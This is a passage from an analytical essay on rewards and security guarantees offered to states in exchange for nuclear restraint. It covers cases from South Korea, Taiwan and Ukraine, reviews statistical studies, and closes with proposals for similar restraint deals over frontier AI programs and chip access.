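| Deal | What the payer gave | How easily the payer could undo it | How easily the builder could undo its side | Who broke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Eight years of fuel oil and two barely started reactors | It could stop the oil within weeks but not recover past deliveries | It could restart the small reactor within months, but the two large ones decayed | The United States fell behind first, and North Korea first broke the ban on building |
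| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions relief and diplomatic relations | It could restore sanctions | It would have had to start again, because the equipment had left the country | Libya hid some chemical shells, and Western governments attacked it in 2011 |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief and access to frozen money | It restored its sanctions within six months | It needed about three years to go well beyond its earlier enrichment level | The United States |
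| Iran, 2026 | Oil waivers and a pause in the blockade | It reversed both within a month | It could close the strait within days, and had not yet given up any nuclear material | Disputed, though Iran attacked ships before the United States resumed air strikes |

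## Security guarantees as payment: allies and the Soviet successor states

North Korea, Libya and Iran each had reason to fear an attack by the government offering them concessions. An American ally that considers building a nuclear weapon usually fears a different country, so Washington can offer it protection in return for not building one.

A guarantee differs from oil or money because it provides some of the same benefit as the weapon. Suppose the builder in the running example wants the weapon for a dispute with a neighbor that will pay it nothing to abstain. It gets 0.20 a year from that dispute now and would get 0.40 with the weapon. A distant protector that was certain to fight for it would also raise its share to 0.40, and one with an even chance of fighting would raise it to 0.30. If the protector would leave as soon as construction began, building would be worth 0.29 a year. The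 builder will therefore abstain if the protector's chance of fighting is at least 45 percent.

Even if the protector would stay whether or not the builder made the weapon, a 50 percent chance of protection would be enough to dissuade the builder, because it would have less use for the weapon. Money provided whether or not it built the weapon would not affect its decision.

Both the builder and its enemy have to believe the guarantee. It costs the protector little until somebody tests it, but then it may cost a war, which is when the protector has most reason to break its word. Guarantees come in three main types:

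- In a treaty alliance with stationed troops, the protector promises to fight for the builder. An attack would probably kill some of the protector's own soldiers, which makes it hard for the protector to stay out.
- In a positive assurance, a state promises some kind of help if the builder is in danger. The help may be only diplomatic.
- In a negative assurance, a state promises not to attack the builder itself. This costs nothing to a state that has no wish to attack, and the builder usually cannot enforce it against one that does.

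### South Korea's plutonium plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee objected strongly and soon began a secret weapons program called Project 890 (Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). In June 1975 Park told *The Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost American nuclear protection (*Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*). In the example above, the builder would start work if a withdrawal cut the protector's chance of fighting from 60 to 40 percent.

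The program depended on a reprocessing plant that South Korea was buying from France. South Korea's ambassador argued that the plant was too small to matter. An American official replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

*Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a State Department memo to Henry Kissinger, proposed how to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant. The United States would threaten to withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for a power reactor, and would warn that other nuclear cooperation was at risk. It would also offer support for a shared regional plant as an alternative. The memo expressly ruled out threats to the alliance.

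Richard Sneider, the American ambassador in Seoul, wanted to bargain more openly. He suggested asking Park to delay the plant for two or three years while at least hinting that Washington understood his interest in a bomb. He also wanted to offer talks on what would happen if American nuclear protection ended. Habib and Lord did not want to trade protection for restraint. They thought Sneider's approach would expose the United States to blackmail whenever it wanted to withdraw troops. They also worried that if the plant went ahead under American inspection, the United States might have to keep forces in South Korea indefinitely as "the price for not exercising its nuclear option".

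The suppliers were easier to deal with. According to *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memo by Kissinger's staffers Lodal and Elliott, France was willing to let South Korea cancel the reprocessing contract if someone reimbursed the French company roughly $4 million. Canada had already made South Korea's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition for selling it a reactor.

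Seoul still refused, and Washington threatened the wider relationship after all. South Korea dropped the French purchase in January 1976 and suspended its weapons program that December, according to a CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had dealt the program a "knockout blow", as History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports.

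That was too optimistic. Lodal and Elliott had warned that South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb would outlast any cancellation, and some of the work continued after 1976, while President Carter was planning to withdraw the remaining American ground troops. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

### Taiwan and the loss of a treaty

Taiwan had a research reactor from Canada that could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. In a 1972 estimate, the CIA judged that Taiwan wanted to be able to build and test a bomb but would probably not go that far, because a test might provoke China and drive away the United States.

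Washington confronted Taiwan over suspicious nuclear work in 1976, 1977 and 1978, according to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). In 1977 it demanded that Taiwan suspend operation of the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and end all work that could lead to bomb material. Taiwan largely complied, and Washington later set out terms on which the reactor could restart. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that the Americans treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

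Chiang also offered to let American scientists live in Taiwan and work in its nuclear program at his government's expense. Taiwan expected any attack to come from China, so unlike Iraq it had little to fear from what the Americans might learn. For the same reason, restraint deals with allies are easier to verify, although Taiwan still hid some of its work.

In December 1978 the United States announced that it would recognize Beijing and end its defense treaty with Taiwan. A few weeks later, a senior Taiwanese official argued at a symposium that Taiwan should develop nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the symposium disagreed. During the 1980s Taiwan tried to get within a few months of a bomb, presumably too close for Washington or Beijing to stop it in time, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*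 (2019).

The effort ended in January 1988, after Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant, defected to the United States. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* describes how Chang's information led Washington to press Taiwan to shut the program down. Taiwan closed the reactor, dismantled a shielded room for handling plutonium and gave up its heavy water.

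Taiwan moved closer to a bomb after losing its defense treaty with the United States, as the theory predicts, but it then gave up the program without getting the treaty back. It still relied on American weapons, and nuclear reactors that needed imported fuel produced about half of its electricity in the mid-1980s. A bomb might also have provoked the Chinese attack it was meant to prevent. A state in that position may choose not to build even under a weak guarantee, because building is so dangerous.

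### Purchase or coercion

If a payment must leave a state better off than if it had never started a nuclear program, Washington coerced South Korea and Taiwan rather than paying them. South Korea kept its alliance and its reactor credits, and Taiwan kept its access to American arms and fuel, but neither got much that it would have lacked without a program.

In the models, threats and payments have much the same effect, because the builder only compares abstaining with building. In the running example, threatening to withdraw an existing benefit worth 0.09 a year as soon as the builder starts work deters it as well as an extra payment of 0.10 does. An alliance that a state would lose by building is in effect a continuing payment for restraint, even if neither government calls it one.

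The distinction matters more to other states that might imitate the builder. They have little reason to start a program if the most they can win is what they already have. Coercion of this kind also works best on states that depend on the United States. Cleary concludes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that governments are most likely to give up enrichment or reprocessing plants when they see their relationship with Washington as vital and think the plants would endanger it. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) makes a similar argument about sanctions.

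However, threatening to withdraw a guarantee can weaken it. If a protector threatens to leave over a plutonium plant, its ally has reason to think it might leave over something else. If the ally then puts the chance that the protector would fight for it at 40 percent instead of 50, it has more reason to build nuclear weapons. Habib and Lord may therefore have been right to leave the alliance out of their first round of threats.

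### South Korea's renewed debate

North Korea's growing arsenal has made the American guarantee harder to believe. If North Korea can strike American cities, South Koreans have to ask whether an American president would risk one to defend Seoul. In most polls since 2022, between 60 and 76 percent of South Koreans have favored building their own bomb. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, uses South Korea to show that the public in a democracy may support an independent nuclear deterrent. In 2017 Burr cited South Korean estimates that the country would need only six to nine months to produce a device it could test.

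President Yoon Suk-yeol raised the possibility of a South Korean bomb in January 2023. That April, Washington agreed to set up the Nuclear Consultative Group, in which the two governments discuss how the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea. It also promised to make its forces more visible, and a submarine armed with nuclear missiles visited Busan in July. In return, South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These measures gave Seoul more information and a chance to give its views, but the American president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

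In November 2025 the Trump administration approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines. It also supported a process leading to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea for peaceful purposes. South Korea committed to invest $350 billion in the United States as part of a wider trade agreement. At the start of 2026, the two governments still had to negotiate much of the nuclear part.

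Fifty years earlier, Washington had worked hard to keep a small reprocessing plant out of South Korea. The country now has a large nuclear power industry that could make use of its own fuel plants, but such plants would also bring it closer to a bomb and so let it demand more in return for restraint. The plants might still be worthwhile if they made South Korea feel less dependent on each new American president, though a better security guarantee would do that without adding to the danger.

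### What Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan held

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in three new states besides Russia. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400, and Belarus 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Thousands of smaller nuclear weapons in Ukraine went to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine held these weapons but could not use them. It took over running the bases and claimed to own the weapons there, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had factories that built missiles and engineers who might eventually have bypassed the codes. But it had no plant for enriching uranium or making warheads, and it depended on Russia to maintain the warheads it had.

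Ukraine wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads, help dismantling the missiles, and a promise that nobody would attack it. In January 1994 it reached a deal with Russia and the United States that split the exchange into steps. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia and receive 100 tons of fuel for its power reactors. The United States would advance Russia $60 million toward the work and give Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling, an amount it later doubled. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

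This part of the deal worked well because each side could hold back its next shipment if the other stopped. Kazakhstan gave up its last warheads in 1995 and Belarus in 1996. Kazakhstan also let an American team remove about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1994 for roughly $25 million in cash and aid.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine had asked for a commitment like that of an alliance, which no nuclear power was willing to give, as Euromaidan Press (2014) explains. On December 5, 1994, it instead signed a short memorandum in Budapest with Russia, Britain and the United States. The text appears in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). The three powers promised to:

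- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defense or as the UN Charter allows
- refrain from economic coercion
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used"
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies
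- consult if a question arose about these commitments

Most of these are negative assurances. The only promise of help applies to nuclear aggression and depends on action by the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Britain and the United States did not promise to send troops or weapons if Russia invaded with conventional forces.

The English title of the Budapest Memorandum refers to "assurances," while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use a word that also means "guarantees." All three versions are equally valid. The difference probably helped Ukraine's government defend the deal at home, but it added no duty to fight, since the promises are much the same in each language.

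The United States and Russia reaffirmed the assurances in 2009, according to Polskie Radio (2025). In early 2014 Russia seized and annexed Crimea, then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for the promised consultations, but Russia did not attend. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. Russian officials have argued that the memorandum ruled out only nuclear attack, or that it no longer applied after Ukraine's change of government in 2014. The first argument contradicts the memorandum's plain wording on borders and force, and nothing in the text supports the second.

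### Whether Ukraine gave up a deterrent

Many Ukrainians believe that the great powers cheated their country of a weapon that would have prevented the war. Russia has never launched such an invasion against a nuclear-armed state, and even a few working missiles might have made it hesitate. Ukraine also gave up its whole arsenal, so it could not restart if the other side broke its promises. The models in the earlier sections predict trouble in this situation.

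Others reply that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent to give up. It would have had to gain control of the weapons, then build the industry to replace aging warheads, while its economy was collapsing. Russia might have attacked to stop it, and Western governments would probably have cut off aid. Farago adds that many Ukrainians did not see Russia as an enemy at the time. Some of their leaders plainly had doubts, though. The Russian parliament had claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol in 1993, and Ukraine insisted on written assurances.

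The second view fits the conditions of 1994 better. Ukraine gave up a chance to build a deterrent, which would have been expensive and risky, and it received money and fuel in return. But Russia still cheated Ukraine by accepting the warheads and later breaking the promises it had made in exchange. Britain and the United States kept the little they had promised. They eventually gave Ukraine far more help than the memorandum required, but promising such help in 1994 might have done more to deter Russia.

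Kazakhstan and Belarus received the same assurances as Ukraine in separate memoranda, according to Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. Russia has kept its promise not to attack either country, but it had little wish to break it. Both stayed in a military alliance with Russia, and Belarus let it station nuclear weapons there again in 2023. The wording was the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain why Russia invaded only Ukraine.

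### When someone else pays

A state that the weapon would not threaten can also pay for restraint. In the running example, a builder that also values the prestige of having a bomb wants 0.40 a year to abstain, while its rival will give at most 0.36. If an outsider contributes the missing 0.04, the two can make a deal.

Spaniel uses Egypt after the 1978 Camp David Accords as an example of such an outside subsidy. Egypt's rival was Israel, but the United States supplied much of the payment. Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 and has received about $1.3 billion in American military aid in most years since 1987. The aid was mainly a reward for peace with Israel, and Egypt's nuclear program was not advanced, so it is hard to say how much of it paid for nuclear restraint.

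Spaniel also discusses Japan, which got Okinawa back, and Australia. Both worried mainly about China and other powers in Asia. Australia considered building a bomb in the 1960s and planned a reactor that would have kept the option open, but it dropped the reactor and ratified the treaty in 1973. Australia already had an American alliance, so it is a better example of a guarantee that was enough by itself than of a new payment.

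### Guarantees between rivals

A state is most likely to accept a security guarantee in place of a weapon when its main enemy is someone other than the guarantor. The enemy must also expect the guarantor to fight, which requires the guarantor to have forces in the country or its own stake in the state's survival. South Korea has had both from the United States for most of the time since 1953, and its interest in a bomb has risen when either seemed in doubt.

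A rival cannot offer the same protection, because it cannot defend the builder against itself. It can give a negative assurance and make it more believable by moving its forces back or giving up weapons suited to a surprise attack. Russia's promises to Ukraine came with no such limits on its conventional forces. A rival can still make a useful promise when breaking it would put its own interests at risk. In 1962 President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and the United States did not invade during the rest of the Cold War. The Soviet Union's ability to retaliate elsewhere, especially around West Berlin, gave the United States a good reason to keep the pledge.

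This suggests that a builder should look for a third state to protect it from the payer. In the earlier example, a 2 percent yearly chance that the payer would overthrow the ruler raised the price of restraint to about 0.36. A protector that cut the risk to 1 percent would lower the price to about 0.33. The payer might therefore benefit from letting its rival have a strong protector, although cheating would then be harder to punish.

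A protecting ally can also lose interest. North Korea has had a defense treaty with China since 1961, but China established relations with South Korea in 1992, much as the United States had recognized Beijing at Taiwan's expense. Taiwan still depended on the United States enough for Washington to stop its nuclear program. China either lacked that influence over North Korea or chose not to use it for fear that the regime would collapse, and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

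## What comparisons across many weapons programs show

Taiwan gave up its bomb project under American pressure, after a defection and while facing the danger of a Chinese attack. Nobody can tell from that case alone how much each factor mattered. Political scientists have therefore compared every known weapons program to see whether states that received rewards stopped more often than states that did not.

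### How many states stopped

*When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, which leaves nine nuclear powers today. The number that went further than exploring and launched a program is less certain. Harvard's Belfer Center gives it as 17 in its summary of the paper, while Bleek's own institute gives 16.

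The share of countries that stopped depends on how much nuclear activity a researcher requires before counting them. If Iran counts as having stopped, 22 of the 31 countries that explored nuclear weapons stopped, or 71 percent. Of the 16 that launched a program, only seven did, or 44 percent. The higher figure includes governments that did little more than study the idea, and they may have been easy to dissuade. Rupal Mehta's dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, uses data on all nuclear weapons activity from 1945 to 2007 and finds that nearly three times as many states stopped as kept their programs.

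Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, also count 31 countries, but theirs are the ones that developed the capacity to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012. A country can have an enrichment plant without wanting a weapon, or explore a weapon without building a plant.

Datasets also disagree about dates, because few governments announce that they have started a weapons program. In the codebook for their dataset, Jo and Gartzke date China's program from a meeting that Mao chaired in January 1956. They date the U.S. program from the creation of a wartime research office, rather than from the earlier committee that President Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter, because they saw no concrete activity before the office. In a study of rewards, moving a date by two years can determine whether an offer came before or after the change it is supposed to explain.

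### Rewards, sanctions and a possible attack

*Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta 2020) tracked, year by year, all the states that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity. It tested which rewards (political, military or economic) and which punishments (economic or military) made a state more likely to end its program.

According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Dr. Rupal Mehta* (2020), the main claim of Mehta's book is that states are most likely to stop their weapons programs when they face a threat of sanctions and also receive a face-saving offer, while an attack remains possible. The offer helps a leader withstand opponents at home, and the possible attack makes refusing dangerous.

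In Mehta's dissertation, which analyzed the tools separately, states that received political or military rewards were more likely to stop, but economic sanctions and military force may have made stopping less likely. These results fit the book's claim if pressure helps mainly when it comes with an offer. Another explanation, suggested by the dissertation's own bargaining model, is that governments mostly threaten the states that want the weapon most. Those states would be the least likely to stop anyway, so the figures don't show that the threats made them more determined.

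In the model, a state with little interest in the weapon will readily accept a reward, but a state that wants it badly will accept only if it thinks an attack is likely. Bas and Coe reached a similar conclusion about deals late in a program.

Mehta found that inducements work better around a change of leader. In Iran, the election of President Rouhani in 2013 coincided with American and European offers and led to the 2015 deal. A new leader can drop a predecessor's program without admitting a mistake. But Rouhani had campaigned on ending Iran's isolation, so the sanctions may have helped him win the election as well as helping to bring about the deal.

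Mehta's chapter on India shows that whether a case counts as a success can depend on when the study ends. The United States persuaded India to suspend its pursuit of nuclear weapons for a time, which would look like a success in a study that ended then. But India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and became a full nuclear power in 1998.

Vivek Thangam praised Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* in a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review but objected that it records sanctions only as present or absent. A penalty on a few individuals therefore counts the same as cutting a whole industry off from the world economy. Thangam also noted that fear of attack is one reason states want the bomb, which makes it hard to tell whether a threat of force slows a program or drives it.

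### Changes in the plants themselves

*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) tracks the number and size of each state's enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1945 to 2012, and records whether the state cut them back or expanded them in the year after each policy. This is a finer measure than whether a program ended. It counts Iran's freeze in 2003 as a cutback and its restart in 2005 as an expansion, whereas the usual coding treats Iran as having a weapons program throughout.

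In the raw figures, states with a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement cut back in 12 percent of years, compared with 5 percent for states without one. Petrovics then estimated the effects of ten policies together, to separate each effect from the others. The table converts six of the results into odds ratios, where 2.0 means the policy doubled the odds of a change and 1.0 means it had no effect.

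| Policy toward the state | Odds of cutting back | Odds of expanding |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Limited defense agreement, such as a promise not to attack | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Foreign aid | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Sanctions over the nuclear program | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Explicit military threat | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Military dispute | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Of these twelve figures, only the 1.8 for nuclear cooperation and both figures for military disputes are statistically distinguishable from no effect at the usual 5 percent threshold. Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best, while coercion and one-time payments such as aid are risky. The results support the claim about cooperation better than the rest, because sanctions and aid show no clear effect in either direction. Military disputes had the largest effect on cutbacks, but a plant bombed by an enemy also counts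 as a cutback.

Petrovics and Mehta agree that some rewards help, but they disagree about threats of force. Mehta sees threats as useful pressure, while Petrovics sees them as a reason for a state to want the bomb more. The evidence on explicit threats is very thin. Petrovics had only 26 cases, each covering one country in one year. The state went on to expand its plants in six of them, or 23 percent, compared with 14 percent without a threat. If two of those six had turned out differently, the rate would have been 15 percent.

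A more serious problem is that at least 32 of the 77 cutbacks in the raw figures must belong to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Petrovics's country totals show only 45 cutbacks by all states outside these five original nuclear powers. The five signed many cooperation agreements and later closed plants they no longer needed, so their record is weak evidence about how to persuade a state not to build. An earlier version of the research design, in slides by Petrovics (2018), left them out.

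The data also do not record why a state received a benefit. The foreign aid measure includes aid given for any reason, so it is a poor test of a payment that would stop if the recipient broke a restraint deal.

The positive effects Petrovics finds are modest. They imply that a package of cooperation in 2005 would have raised the odds of an Iranian cutback by a little over 40 percent. If the yearly chance was initially 8 percent, the average in the data, the package would have raised it to about 11 percent.

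Fuhrmann found that cooperation agreements made states more likely to start weapons programs. Fuhrmann and Petrovics can both be right, because Petrovics studied states that already had programs. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in a 2019 study that the agreements discouraged new programs, which conflicts with Fuhrmann's finding more directly.

### Success that leaves no record

Sanctions can work by deterring states from starting weapons programs, an effect that a study of existing programs will miss. Miller argues this in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, using a sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a list of American sanctions over nuclear programs. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, which gave states that relied on the United States for trade or protection good reason not to start. The states that started anyway were mostly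 isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions did not stop them.

Suppose twenty states are considering a weapons program, and fifteen of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions stops all fifteen. The other five go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. The record of imposed sanctions then has one success in five cases, although the policy stopped sixteen of the twenty states.

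*Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation* (Bekaj, 2025) puts the success rate of sanctions at 20 to 30 percent, with Libya and South Africa as the only states that gave up their nuclear weapons programs voluntarily. Bekaj takes this as a reason to offer inducements too. That may be good advice, but the low rate is weak support for it. A very effective threat of sanctions would produce the same figure, because it would deter most states in advance and leave only the most determined ones to be sanctioned.

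In a seminar at the Belfer Center, Petrovics reported that threats of sanctions between 1945 and 2012 were particularly ineffective against nuclear programs, and that failed threats hurt the sanctioning state's credibility later. This contradicts Miller less than it seems to, because a government usually makes an explicit threat after a state has already ignored the general threat of sanctions.

Datasets of weapons programs can miss successful rewards, just as they miss successful threats. In the running example, a builder that receives slightly more than 0.30 a year never starts its program, so it never enters the dataset. The payer's failures do enter, because a builder that is offered too little goes ahead. If payers offered enough in all but a few cases, a researcher who looked only at active programs would see only those few and conclude that payment doesn't work.

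A researcher could include states that never started a weapons program, but most of them had no interest in a bomb. The few that wanted one but settled for something else are very hard to identify, especially when they settled for an alliance that would have existed anyway.

### Whether security guarantees reduce interest in the bomb

Alliances are better documented than most rewards, and they cover states with and without weapons programs. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) combined a statistical comparison with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

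In *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, Sukin reports that other researchers have reached conflicting results. Sukin mainly objects that the earlier statistical studies count a formal defense treaty as a guarantee, whether or not the ally believes in it. South Korea, for instance, started its weapons program while its treaty was still in force.

Sukin also thinks a guarantee can be too believable, because the ally may fear that its protector will drag it into a nuclear war. In 2021 Sukin asked 1,233 people in Britain about an imagined Russian attack on a NATO country, and varied how firmly the United States seemed committed to NATO's defense. A firmer American commitment increased support for spending on Britain's own nuclear forces. The fear has a precedent in Britain, where ministers in the 1950s wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to gain influence over Washington. But the survey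 measured public opinion in a country that already had nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence that a firm guarantee would lead a government without them to build them.

In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) give guarantees an important but conditional role. They argue that a state wants nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers, and that it can get them only if it is strong enough relative to its enemies. They require more of an ally than a signed treaty. They code a lesser nuclear power, such as Britain or France, as a nuclear ally only if it has taken part in a crisis against the state's enemy.

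Cause and effect can also run the other way. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, shows that a state's move toward the bomb can lead a great power to strengthen its commitment, much as South Korea's renewed interest in nuclear weapons brought it the Nuclear Consultative Group in 2023. The strongest guarantees would then go to the allies most tempted to build, which would make guarantees look less effective in the statistics than they are. Bleek and Lorber's result is somewhat more convincing because it appeared despite this bias.

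### States that stopped without a payment

Some governments gave up their programs mainly for domestic reasons. Sweden explored building a bomb after the Second World War and dropped the idea in the 1960s. The governing Social Democrats were divided over it, and the armed forces came to prefer spending the money on conventional weapons. Sweden closed its nuclear program before finishing a pilot plant for bomb material. Other countries also had some influence, because cheap American reactor fuel made Sweden's own fuel program less attractive, and Swedish officers expected Western help in a war with the Soviet Union.

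South Africa built six nuclear bombs, and President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them after taking office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving neighboring Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. The government probably did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. South Africa did not admit to having had the bombs until 1993, after it had destroyed them, so it was hardly trying to trade them for concessions. Bekaj counts South Africa as a case where sanctions worked, but the heaviest sanctions were a response to apartheid.

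De Klerk was also a new leader. Part of the effect Mehta found around leadership changes may come from new leaders who would have stopped without an offer.

Brazil had less to fear than South Africa. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Yet his navy was working on uranium enrichment at the time. Brazil and Argentina returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and later opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors. In the running example, a builder gives up the weapon without any concession once it would raise the builder's chance of winning only from 0.3 to 0.4, because the gain no longer covers the build cost.

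A state may also stop because it can easily start again. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, found that nuclear latency makes a state more likely to build a bomb but also more likely to abandon its program, since it could restart more easily. They also found that the nonproliferation regime makes states with programs less likely to abandon them. The most likely reason is the selection Miller describes, in which the treaty keeps less committed governments from starting, so those that do start are more determined.

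States that would have stopped without a reward can make rewards look more effective than they are, because a payer prefers to make offers it expects the other side to accept. Suppose ten states with weapons programs each have a 60 percent chance of stopping and ten others each have a 10 percent chance, whatever anyone offers them. The payer offers rewards to eight of the first group and two of the second. On average, five of the ten rewarded states will stop, compared with two of the ten unrewarded ones. The rewards will seem to have more than doubled the success rate, even though they had no effect.

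Researchers try to correct for this by comparing states with similar wealth, enemies and technical skill. But they cannot observe how much a government wants the bomb, which the state offering concessions was trying to judge when it chose the recipient.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

States have launched only 16 or 17 weapons programs ever, so a few disputed cases can change the result. Splitting each program into years produces hundreds of observations, but forty years of Pakistani policy are not forty independent tests. Rewards are also scarce. The Arms Control Association's *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, a book review, notes that governments rarely use them today. Its example of rewards and penalties working together dates from 1969, when West Germany decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

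Secret concessions are a different source of error in the datasets. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and his officials denied for years that there had been a trade. A researcher working from the public record would have credited the Soviet withdrawal mostly to threats. Governments have the same reasons to hide concessions over nuclear programs, so the datasets probably omit some of them, which makes coercion look more effective than it was.

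Researchers have recently argued mostly for combining tools. In *Preventing Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Wallensteen and Bekaj recommend pairing sanctions with explicit inducements and inspections, and keeping the option to restore the sanctions if the other side cheats. In *Atomic Backfires* (2025), Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics collected studies of nuclear policies that made matters worse, including sanctions threats and attacks on young programs. Moraes complained in a 2026 review, *Quando a política nuclear falha*, that the book uses "backfire" for everything from plain failure to a harmful side effect of a policy that partly worked, and that some chapters don't make clear what caused the bad result.

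The comparisons moderately support the view that believable security guarantees and lasting cooperation make restraint more likely. The evidence that rewards work best alongside pressure is weaker, and it comes partly from case studies of the same few countries on which the idea was based. None of the studies can show how large a concession has to be, or how many of the states that accepted one would have stopped without it. Nor do they show that concessions fail, because the most successful ones would be the hardest to find.

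Past patterns may also be a poor guide to the next case. Kaplow built statistical models of proliferation from one period at a time, tested them on other periods, and found that the causes have shifted. Mehta's dissertation data end in 2007 and Petrovics's in 2012. Since then, the United States has left the Iran deal and then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and a government now weighing an American offer will know about both.

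## What has been offered or proposed for AI

No state has publicly accepted a concession for giving up a frontier AI program, so a government weighing an American offer would have no earlier AI deal to compare it with. Researchers have proposed several such deals since 2023, and governments have started to attach conditions to sales of advanced chips. The state seeking restraint could offer computing power, income, use of its AI models, a share in control of the technology, or a promise not to attack.

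Most proposals concern states without a frontier AI program, a group that includes nearly every country. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies the frontier AI states at the start of 2025 as mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up.

Benefit sharing means giving other states access to AI systems, computing power, or the income and discoveries they produce. The paper separates three motives for it:

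- raising incomes in poorer countries
- helping those countries develop AI on their own terms
- serving the leading states' own goals, such as getting other governments to follow safety rules

Only the last of these gives a state reason to ask for restraint in return. Helping countries develop their own AI works against a restraint deal, because they will want chips and training methods they could use to build frontier models. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. Any restraint deal is open to this charge, because the state offering the benefit must be ready to withdraw it.

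### Models and chips for states without frontier programs

A state that offers a rival access to a model running on its own computers can cut off that access within minutes. If it instead hands over the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), the rival can copy them and keep using them after breaking the deal.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States give other countries access to useful AI applications to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning a state's own computing power for frontier AI. The receiving state would promise nothing in return and could still build its own, but it would have less reason to, much as an ally with a reliable protector has less reason to build nuclear weapons.

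In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an agreement with explicit duties, loosely modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its democratic allies would lead it, and the countries that gained most from frontier AI would have to share the benefits. Other members could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training for local experts, and cash.

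In return, members would hold any frontier AI within their borders to common safety standards. They would also help keep chips, cloud computing and dangerous models away from states outside the agreement. They could still build frontier AI themselves. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software. O'Keefe worries that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave and keep its chips and model weights.

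Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to advanced chips as the reward. An international agency would certify that a state regulates frontier training properly, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only certified states could import the most advanced chips. A state would have to prevent unsafe or secret training runs but could still train frontier models openly. Belfield suggests starting with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity, then adding random audits and later monitoring features on the chips.

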